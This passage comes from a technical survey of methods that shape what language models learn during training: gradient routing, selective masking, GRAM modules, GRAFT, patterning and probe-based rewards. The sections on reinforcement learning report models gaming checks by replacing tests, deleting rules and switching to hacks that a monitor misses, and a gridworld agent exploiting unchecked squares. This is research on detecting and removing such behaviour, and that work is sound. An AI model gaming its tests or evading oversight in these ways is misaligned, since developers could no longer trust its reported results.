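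The forecast can also underestimate how well steering works. C for sycophancy was already slightly negative before any defence, at −0.0013, yet steering cut the trait from 94.2 to 37.1. For a trait of answering in Spanish, C was still slightly positive with the vector added, yet steering blocked the trait completely. The size of the change in C is no better a predictor. On Llama, steering moved C to −0.0646, about three times as far below zero as on Qwen2.5-7B, but left much more of the evil trait.

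A vector with a favourable cosine is thus worth trying, but it still has to be tested by training with it. Checking the cosine first saves little time at this scale, since a full training run on the evil data takes about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU. The check would save much more time on a large model, but Grant and colleagues tested none with more than 14 billion parameters.

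## Confining what is learned to chosen weights

Preventative steering and concept ablation try to keep a trait out of a model. Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material, but confines it to weights that developers can delete after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method. Developers do not have to find a concept inside the network, because they decide in advance where it will go, but they do need labels on at least some of the data.

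### Masks in the backward pass

The mask in gradient routing depends on the example. Cloud and colleagues put it on the error signal as it travels back through the network. Let v be any number the network computes, and let u stand for each later number that depends directly on v. For training example i, the rule is

gradient at v = Σᵤ αᵢ(v, u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. An α of 0 blocks the gradient from u back to v, so example i can't change the weights behind v through that path. The forward pass stays the same, and the whole network still helps to predict every example.

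As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has two blocks of weights, one to keep and one to remove, and learns from general text and biology text. The model's skill at each kind of text is the sum of the two blocks' contributions, and the target for each skill is 1. At every step, each block that the training example is allowed to change increases its contribution by a quarter of the remaining error.

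| Training | Kept block | Removable block | Skill after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, general text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary, biology | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routed, general text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Routed, biology | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Routed, biology half labelled | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the last row, labelled and unlabelled biology examples alternate. The first labelled example raises the removable block to 0.25, leaving an error of 0.75. The next example, which is unlabelled, adds 0.1875 to both blocks. Each later pair adds 0.375 times as much as the pair before, so the kept block ends at 0.3. If the developers had instead thrown out the labelled half and trained on the rest, the unlabelled examples would have taught the model biology completely.

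### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers. On chosen tokens in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. Afterwards they deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

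When every forest story was labelled, the effect of data filtering (training a fresh model without those stories) best survived retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, both before and after retraining. Nardo (2025) reports in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering when half of those stories were labelled. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when more data was routed.

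In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the model severely, raising the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69 and the loss on general web text by 1.94. The researchers then briefly trained the model on web text to repair it and retrained it on two biology documents. Afterwards, the biology loss was 0.18 above its original level and the web loss was 0.03 above. The biology figure was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the removal extended beyond those tokens.

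They also trained an agent by reinforcement learning to navigate a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but the training process could check only some episodes to see which of the two it had reached. The agent could see which squares were subject to checks. Its network had one module for diamonds, one for ghosts and a gate that mixed them. In checked episodes, the mask let only the module matching what the agent had reached learn. In the others, both modules learned as usual. After training, the researchers used the diamond module alone.

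An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts that were checked and walk to nearby ones that weren't. Training only on checked episodes taught the agent almost nothing. With routing, the agent did fairly well with oversight as low as 1 percent, and at 5 percent it matched the other methods at 30 percent. The experiment used a tiny network in a very simple world. The approach also requires the remaining module to behave sensibly on its own, and Cloud and colleagues say this won't always be true.

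### Why unlabelled examples may settle in the right place

Cloud and colleagues call the spread beyond labelled data "absorption". Training on labelled examples builds features in the removable region. Those features also help predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error that would otherwise train other weights to learn the same thing. The half-labelled row of the table shows this effect.

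Second, a region that already has a useful feature can learn faster. Suppose a block's contribution is u × v, where u is how strongly its feature responds to biology and v is how strongly the feature affects the output. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a small step with learning rate η and error e raises the contribution by about ηe(u² + v²). If u and v are both 0.8 in the removable block and 0.1 in the kept block, the gains are 1.28ηe and 0.02ηe, a ratio of 64 to 1 even without a mask.

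Real networks may not behave this way. One commenter on Nardo's essay expected the error passing back through the removable weights to train the same knowledge into earlier layers, which the developers keep. Nardo adds that the removable region has to be large enough to hold all the knowledge, or the rest will end up in other weights.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) routed gradients from repeated text to one set of neurons and gradients from all other text to another. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. As training went on, removing the neurons for repeated text did increasing harm to the model's general performance.

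In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried to fix such problems with a variant called selective gradient masking. It divides the data into three parts and treats each differently.

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Removable only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | All |
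| Confidently labelled as wanted | Removable weights set to zero | Kept only |

The last row gives the network practice at working without the removable weights, so that deleting them later should do less harm.

Shilov and colleagues also moved the mask from the activations to the weight gradients. The original method blocks the gradient at an activation, which changes the error that reaches all earlier layers. Masking a neuron this way also doesn't protect its outgoing weights, because their gradient comes from the neuron's activation and the error later in the network. The new method runs the backward pass normally, then sets the gradients of all the kept weights to zero in every layer. Labelled examples therefore can't train earlier layers in the way the commenter feared, although unlabelled ones still can.

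To measure how much knowledge is learned outside the removable weights, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and aimed to remove the Spanish. The removable weights were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. With filtering, it would be 100 percent by definition. Leakage stayed below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

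To check for absorption, Shilov and colleagues switched off all the masks in a trained model and measured the gradients from each language. Spanish text mainly changed the removable weights, relative to their size. But the kept weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. They suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters.

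### What removal costs and how long it lasts

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so some biology remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. They compared masking against a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

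A compute penalty of 5 percent in the table means that ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 5 percent less compute. The last column gives the number of steps of further training on biology needed to return to the biology loss of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Cost in general knowledge | Cost in related sciences | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 |
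| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 |
| Selective masking | 5% | 38% | 350 |

The filters produced a net gain because the compute they saved went to training on other articles. The later unlearning method RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of a subject, withstood only 50 steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports more generally that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

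Masking did far better than RMU but only slightly better than the weak filter. It delayed relearning by 25 more steps than the filter did, and it reduced performance in related sciences much more. Part of the delay may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. Compared with partly trained filtered models of similar general ability, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one.

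Shilov and colleagues reply that filtering will get harder as models grow, because larger models can learn from the few harmful documents that a filter misses. In the bilingual tests, masking removed more than filtering whenever the classifier missed some of the Spanish. They did not test a filter that works on single tokens, which would be a stronger baseline on Wikipedia than one that drops whole articles.

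### Several removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Developers could then leave a virology module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

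In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On virology text, the main network and the virology module both ran, but the module learned from every batch and the main network from only half of them. On a fifth of the general batches, the software switched on a randomly chosen module, so that the main network would work with or without one.

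Roland and colleagues score models by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. GRAM scored close to separate models trained on filtered data, but needed one training run instead of five. The removal also resisted fine-tuning on half a million tokens of the removed subject, while MaxEnt, a later unlearning method, lost most of its effect. In a smaller test on children's stories, fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt.

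However, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment and at every scale. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, then trained a low-rank adapter for each subject, which developers can leave out. Routing may therefore be unnecessary when the labels are complete.

GRAM had a clear advantage when half of the data lost their labels. After removal, its ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. GRAM's modules also worked better together than the adapters did. With all four modules switched on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas combining the adapters worsened performance on every subject.

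Removal became more effective as models grew, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still performed better on the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. The two largest sizes had only one run each. It is unclear how to teach such a model to follow instructions without weakening the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

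### Reinforcement learning with a faulty monitor

The gridworld agent learned to exploit gaps in the checks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in language models that learn reward hacking. A common defence is to penalise every response that a monitor flags as a hack. If the monitor misses some kinds of hack, the model learns from the penalties to use those instead.

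Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a pretrained model, one to keep and one to delete. Each response trains both sets unless a monitor flags it as a hack, in which case it trains only the removable set, with the gradient doubled. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a reward signal. The researchers also train the kept set by itself on a separate task that doesn't allow hacking.

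In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, in a program that came with its own test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number be used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced tests.

With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26 percent of its answers. A developer who could detect only test replacement would have thought the problem was solved. With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of answers. Deleting the removable neurons cut all hacking to 1.6 percent, below the 4.7 percent the model started with. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. A version that didn't use the monitor but deleted half the new neurons hacked in about 22 percent of answers,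 so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking in this experiment but did not eliminate it, and both left the model worse at the task. But in a set-up where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and a fifth of those had labels. When later instructed to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 new tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent, and one trained like the GRAFT model but without routing cheated on about 80 percent. These differences are large, but they come from a single training run per method. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

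Absorption may not be the reason GRAFT works. In the arithmetic experiment, the full model already earned its reward through the hack the monitor could see, so training put little pressure on it to find the others. That can't explain the programming result, where the data were fixed. There, the removable neurons may have made the unlabelled hacks easy to predict, leaving less for the kept neurons to learn, much as an inoculation adapter does. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in that test, which suggests that something else also contributes. But in exploratory tests on small models, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

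### Choosing what to separate

Developers have to name the unwanted material before training, so they could not have set aside weights for a surprise such as emergent misalignment.

Cloud and colleagues argue that the labels can cover much less than what the method removes. In one of their models, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The words most closely tied to that entry then included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. So a developer needs some examples of a problem but perhaps not a full description of it.

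How far this extends depends on the case. In one of Ward and colleagues' small tests, a model did sums and earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" or "actually". GRAFT removed the habit when the monitor could detect only "indeed". When the researchers swapped the words the monitor could and couldn't detect, the final model still hacked about 60 percent of the time. A developer who doesn't know what the monitor misses can't tell which case applies.

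The same uncertainty affects the results on noisy labels. Shilov and colleagues removed labels at random in their bilingual tests, and so did Roland and colleagues, but real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that discuss a dangerous method in unfamiliar terms. The monitors in Ward's reinforcement learning experiments had blind spots of this sort, but the researchers designed them and they were simple. Roland and colleagues describe labeling errors that depend on content as an open problem.

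Useful knowledge may also be inseparable from what developers remove. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that this favours routing, because a filter would have to discard most of biology, whereas routing could in principle isolate a narrower ability. They accept that some loss may be unavoidable, and Roland and colleagues say that a clean separation may be impossible by any method.

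The trade-off can be steep. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the sensitive topics in the children's stories could change the main network. Going from never to always raised the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on the removed topics. Strict masking also limits what the removable part can learn. Before removal, ordinary training could have matched Shilov's Wikipedia model in biology with 85 percent less compute, so the model would be of little use to a vetted biologist. Looser masking cut that figure to 30 percent. After removal, the figure for the loosely masked model was still 88 percent, compared with about 95 percent for filtering.

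## Reweighting data to grow or prevent an internal circuit

Patterning controls how much each training example counts and leaves every weight free to learn, whereas gradient routing controls which weights an example can change. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) measures how small changes in the training data would shift a model's internal structure, then works backwards from a desired structure to the data that should produce it.

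Deleting a direction from the gradient leaves an error that the model may reduce by another route. Reweighting the data can avoid this, because an example with a weight of zero adds nothing to the training loss. The model then has no pressure to learn what that example would have taught it, unless other examples teach the same thing.

### Susceptibility

A training run ends at one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings fit the data almost as well. Which ones do depends on how the model works inside. Weights that a circuit relies on can't move far without raising the loss, whereas unused weights can move a long way. Wang and Murfet therefore study a whole cloud of settings around the trained one, in which a setting w has probability proportional to

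exp(−nβL(w))

Here L(w) is the average loss, n is the number of training examples, and β sets how sharply the distribution concentrates on weights with low loss. When β is 1, this is essentially the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data.

An observable φ is any number that depends on the weights, and its average over the cloud describes something about the model. The susceptibility of φ to a training example z is how fast that average changes as a small share s of the data moves to z:

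χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/ds at s = 0

Nobody has to change the data to measure this, because the derivative equals a covariance over the original cloud:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cloud has just two equally likely settings. In one, φ is 1 and the loss on z is 0.5 above average. In the other, φ is 0 and the loss on z is 0.5 below average. The covariance is 0.25, so the susceptibility is −0.25. Giving z more weight makes the first setting less likely, because it predicts z badly, and the average of φ falls.

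The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a field. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, use a simulated magnet to show why measuring susceptibilities reveals internal structure. They divided a grid of spins, which tend to line up with their neighbours, into two halves with a wall that had one small gap. At moderate temperatures, a single spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the random fluctuations were enough to show where the wall was.

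Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Structural Inference*. Their observable for an attention head is the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Each token of training text then has one susceptibility per head, and tokens that engage the same heads have similar sets of susceptibilities.

### The local learning coefficient

The other quantity Wang and Murfet use is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain a solution. Consider all the settings near a solution whose loss is within a small margin ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. The LLC is

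λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] in the limit as ε goes to zero

so it is the number of times the volume halves when the margin halves. If a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the allowed region is a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, and λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then divides the area by only √2, and λ is 0.5. The second solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less precision to specify.

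When two solutions A and B compete, the theory gives their relative probability as roughly

ln(odds of A over B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the first term vanishes and the one with the lower LLC is more probable. With 200,000 examples, an LLC that is lower by 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1 in its favor. This suggests that we can choose between solutions with equal loss by changing the data so that the unwanted one has a higher LLC. The LLC is proportional to the average excess loss over the cloud, so it can serve as an observable, and its susceptibility shows which examples would raise it.

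### Working backwards to the data

Put the susceptibilities into a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each example or kind of example. Apart from a constant factor, a small change Δq in the data changes the observables by

Δμ = χ Δq

To get a chosen change in the observables, the researcher inverts this:

Δq = χ⁺ Δμ

The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many other changes would also achieve it.

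In the simplest case, two structures each respond to a different pattern in the data, with couplings of 2 and 0.5. The matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the target is (1, 1), the data shifts are 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, so the weakly coupled structure requires four times the shift.

Measurement errors also do the most harm when couplings are weak. If both couplings were really 0.1 higher than measured, the first structure would change by 1.05 and the second by 1.2. A large shift is also less likely to stay within the range where the response is linear. If a coupling is zero, no reweighting of these data can change that structure. Matrices in practice are not diagonal, but the singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pairs of this kind, each linking one combination of observables to one combination of examples.

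### The induction circuit

Wang and Murfet's first test was on the induction circuit, one of the best understood circuits in language models. When a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit predicts "cat". Attention heads in an early layer record which token came before each position. Induction heads in a later layer use this record to find the token that followed the earlier "the" and copy it.

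The model was a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. Earlier work had found that the second principal component of the model's susceptibility matrix separates tokens that repeat an earlier pair from other tokens. It also separates the induction circuit from the rest of the network. By the equation above, the best way to strengthen or weaken the circuit is to reweight tokens according to their position on that component.

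The researchers gave tokens that scored above 0 on the component a weight of 1, gave those that scored below −2 a new weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and interpolated in between. They trained four models with each new weight. A token that scored −1 had a weight of 0.5 when the new weight was 0 and 2.5 when it was 4.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated pairs was about a tenth of its usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed sooner and ended up stronger. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

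Suppressing the tokens also had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The unmodified weights gave the lowest loss on ordinary text and a weight of 0 gave the highest, so even the models with extra induction heads were slightly worse overall.

A model unsurprisingly fails to learn a skill when training ignores the tokens that require it. The experiment's contribution is using susceptibilities to identify those tokens without a rule for repeated pairs. However, Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with such a rule or with the same weights assigned to random tokens.

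Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters to affect when induction heads form. They scored each training sample's influence by estimating how much it would change an induction head's performance, using only the gradients of that head's own weights. They then deleted or duplicated up to 10 percent of the samples during the period when the heads normally form. Deleting the most influential samples made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Making the same changes to an equal number of random samples, as a control, had little effect.

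But both kinds of model eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads kept developing when Chen and colleagues ignored 95 percent of the samples in a stretch of training. They conclude that influential samples mainly set how fast the circuit forms, since the circuit helps predict ordinary text of all kinds. Wang and Murfet probably had to suppress the relevant tokens everywhere and throughout training to achieve near-total prevention. A developer who removed only the most influential samples from a dataset would more likely delay the circuit than prevent it, and a short test run might not show the difference.

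The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent in all four model sizes, with no detectable harm to general language modelling. Patterns found in the 14-million-parameter model worked better on the 160-million-parameter model than patterns found in the larger model. Researchers could therefore save compute by doing the measurements on a small model.

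### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment is closer to what McGrath wants from intentional design, because the training data don't favour either outcome. The task, which comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues, is to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. A model can check the nesting, or it can just check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The two rules give different answers only for sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each in the wrong order. The training data contain no such sequences, so both rules score perfectly in training.

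The test measures accuracy on the missing sequences. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores near 0. Most models trained on the original data learn to count.

To favour nesting, the target is to lower the LLC of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution by the same amount. If the two rows of the susceptibility matrix are uncorrelated and equally large, the inversion gives each example x a change in weight proportional to

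χ(counting, x) − χ(nesting, x)

So examples that complicate counting more than they complicate nesting get extra weight. Wang and Murfet measured this difference on 1,024 training sequences, using the three models that most clearly checked nesting and the three that most clearly counted.

The sequences at one extreme were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(()())))", which should complicate nesting. "Almost equal" sequences, at the other extreme, should complicate counting. Their counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and they spend more of their length with a surplus of closing parentheses than of opening ones, as in "))(())". Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so neither kind indicates which rule to use.

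The researchers wrote programs to generate more sequences of each kind and swapped them in for some of the incorrect sequences in the original data. They trained 100 models on each dataset and measured LLCs on 15 of Li's original models.

| Training data | Predicted LLC change | Measured LLC change | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Nesting rises | Nesting rises, counting barely changes | 0.004 |
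| More "almost equal" | Counting rises | Both fall, nesting much further | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences in the training data, all 100 models learned to count. With more "almost equal" ones, the models moved towards nesting on average, but many still counted. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to "almost equal" sequences being less rare. About 3,700 in 100,000 random sequences are "almost equal", while only about 500 are "almost nested", so adding more "almost nested" sequences changes the data more.

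The second dataset was meant to make counting more complex, but instead it made nesting simpler. This still shifted the odds in the intended direction because they depend only on the difference between the two LLCs. Suppose nesting starts with an LLC of 12 and counting with 10, so counting has the advantage. Raising counting to 13 would give nesting the advantage, but so would lowering nesting to 9 and counting to 9.5.

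Wang and Murfet suspect that the change, which removed 67,100 of the 100,000 incorrect sequences, was too large for the linear approximation. The way they chose the sequences may also have contributed. They looked for a large gap between the two susceptibilities, but an example can have a large gap because it simplifies nesting, even if it doesn't complicate counting. They also took a step that the equations don't cover. They couldn't interpret the most extreme sequences at the "almost equal" end, which were correctly nested, so they based their program on the incorrect ones, which were nearly as extreme.

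The experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify data that change how a model generalises, but weaker evidence that the theory predicts what happens inside the model. It also required finished models of both kinds to measure. Wang and Murfet hope to use the method against reward hacking and similar problems by making the unwanted solution more complex, but developers may not have a model that already generalises the way they want.

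### A larger test on reward models

Both experiments used very small models, but *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, because the answers people preferred in the training data tend to be longer. RM-Bench measures this bias with three kinds of comparison. The better answer is more elaborate in the easy ones, both answers have the same style in the normal ones, and the worse answer is more elaborate in the hard ones.

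The observables here were losses on parts of the benchmark, not measures of a circuit. The main target was to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on normal and hard ones. The researchers computed a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs and retrained the reward model. A second target set separate goals for easy, normal and hard comparisons in each of five subject areas. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

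| Test | Ordinary training | Three goals | Fifteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the model gained 14.2 points on hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on easy ones. It relied less on style, as intended, but was no better at judging answers overall. With fifteen goals, the RM-Bench average rose slightly, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Weighting pairs by length alone did much worse than patterning, so the susceptibilities evidently reflect more than a preference for short answers.

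The three-goal version also did unexpected damage on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On RM-Bench's easy comparisons of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27, apparently because they reward length, but these pairs also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points and the gain on hard comparisons remained. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, people can look for the cause of a side effect in the data. Patterning doesn't need to start from a named concept, unlike the concept-level filtering in the next section.

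The same data weights worked on other Gemma 2 models without new measurements, adding 16.0 points on hard comparisons at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, they added only 2.8. So the weights capture something about the data that is shared within a model family but not by every model.

### What the theory assumes, and changing the data during a run

The theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train models by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. The parentheses results are consistent with this assumption, which has some support but has not been proved.

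The measurements are also uncertain. The researchers sample the cloud of weights by running gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the trained model. Elliott and Murfet prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026) that estimates of susceptibility converge to the correct values as the amount of data grows, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling itself lacks good theoretical guarantees. Even an accurate estimate of the matrix can give an inaccurate inverse, as the weak coupling in the two-by-two example shows.

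In practice, the linear approximation is also used for changes that are not small. In the reward model, the changes it prescribed were about as large as the losses themselves, and with three goals, 5.3 percent of the weights came out negative. For these, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which is not quite what the equation calls for. They use the theory to choose the direction of the change in the data and set its size by trial and error.

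In both papers, the data weights stay fixed once training begins. The researchers train a model, measure it, work out new weights and train again from the start. In McGrath's terms this is still mostly open-loop, although measurements guide the correction. Wang and Murfet describe an online version that would measure the model as it trains and keep adjusting the data, but they leave it to future work, and Wang and colleagues do not test it either. Chen and colleagues come closest to the online version by intervening only while the heads are forming, but they too choose the samples in advance.

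An online version could update the data weights as the model changes. This would help because susceptibilities describe one model at one moment, and a structure that has barely begun to form may respond to different data from a finished one. Repeated small changes would also suit a linear approximation better than one large change. A brief intervention might be enough if ordinary data can finish a structure once it has started to form.

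The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Measuring all the tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, and a more limited measurement at a single checkpoint took about three times as much. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computation for compute-optimal training grows with the square of a model's size, while the computation for measuring a checkpoint grows in proportion to its size. If so, a measurement that takes three times as much computation as training at 3 million parameters would take about 3 percent as much at 300 million, provided the number of components and examples to measure stayed the same, which it probably would not. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, before any retraining.

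## Rewards and preference data edited through internal features

Patterning changes how much each training example counts. Developers can also leave the examples alone and use concepts read from the model's activations to change what they reward the model for. Two Goodfire papers do this. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) build a reward from probes to teach a behaviour that takes a lot of resources to check. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Usha Bhalla and colleagues, finds concepts that a preference dataset rewards by accident and subtracts them.

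### Four probes for hallucinated claims

Reinforcement learning takes the fewest resources when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Checking a long factual answer takes a capable model with web search, and one answer can contain dozens of claims. Prasad and colleagues propose that a model's activations often carry information about whether it is making something up, even if the model can't report this when asked. A probe can read that information with little compute.

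The experiments used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 training questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemma answered each question four times. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed every checkable claim in the answers, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up twice. Gemini labeled 65 percent of the nearly 5 million claims as supported and 23 percent as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

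Gemma then kept each unsupported claim, withdrew it or tried to replace it with a correct one. Gemini graded most of the withdrawals and replacements. Only 15 percent of the replacements fixed the error. Withdrawals succeeded 69 percent of the time, but Gemma withdrew just 13 percent of the claims.

These labels trained four probes, all small networks that read one or two of Gemma's layers.

| Probe | Reads | Predicts |
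|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Each token of an answer | Whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before |
| Classification | One claim | Whether the claim is hallucinated |
| Correction | A proposed replacement | Whether it fixes the error without adding another |
| Retraction | A proposed withdrawal | Whether it withdraws the right thing |

The localisation and classification probes find claims to work on, and the other two supply the reward.

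### Turning the scores into a reward

During training, the classification probe flags any claim that it rates at least 70 percent likely to be hallucinated. The software samples 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim and rewards them as follows:

- An attempt that is illegible, badly formatted or too long earns −0.2.
- An attempt that is vague, mentions the grading set-up or keeps the claim earns 0.
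- A replacement earns the correction probe's probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The ceiling drops to 0.65 if the replacement isn't specific enough.
- A withdrawal earns the retraction probe's probability minus a penalty, limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65.

The original Gemma judges legibility and vagueness. The update then compares each attempt with the average for its claim.

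Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so without the lower ceiling the model might withdraw everything. The penalty also rises whenever withdrawals exceed 40 percent of attempts. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the retraction probe scores a withdrawal at 0.9. The withdrawal then earns (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, which is less than a replacement with a 60 percent chance of being right would earn.

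The probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. If they read the model being trained instead, training could raise the reward either by improving the corrections or by shifting the model's activations until bad corrections scored well. With a frozen copy, the model can affect the score only through the text it writes. Some wordings might still fool the probes, which is one reason for the legibility checks and for a penalty on drifting far from a reference model. Freezing the copy also keeps the probes from going out of date as the trained model's weights change.

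### What the 58 percent consists of

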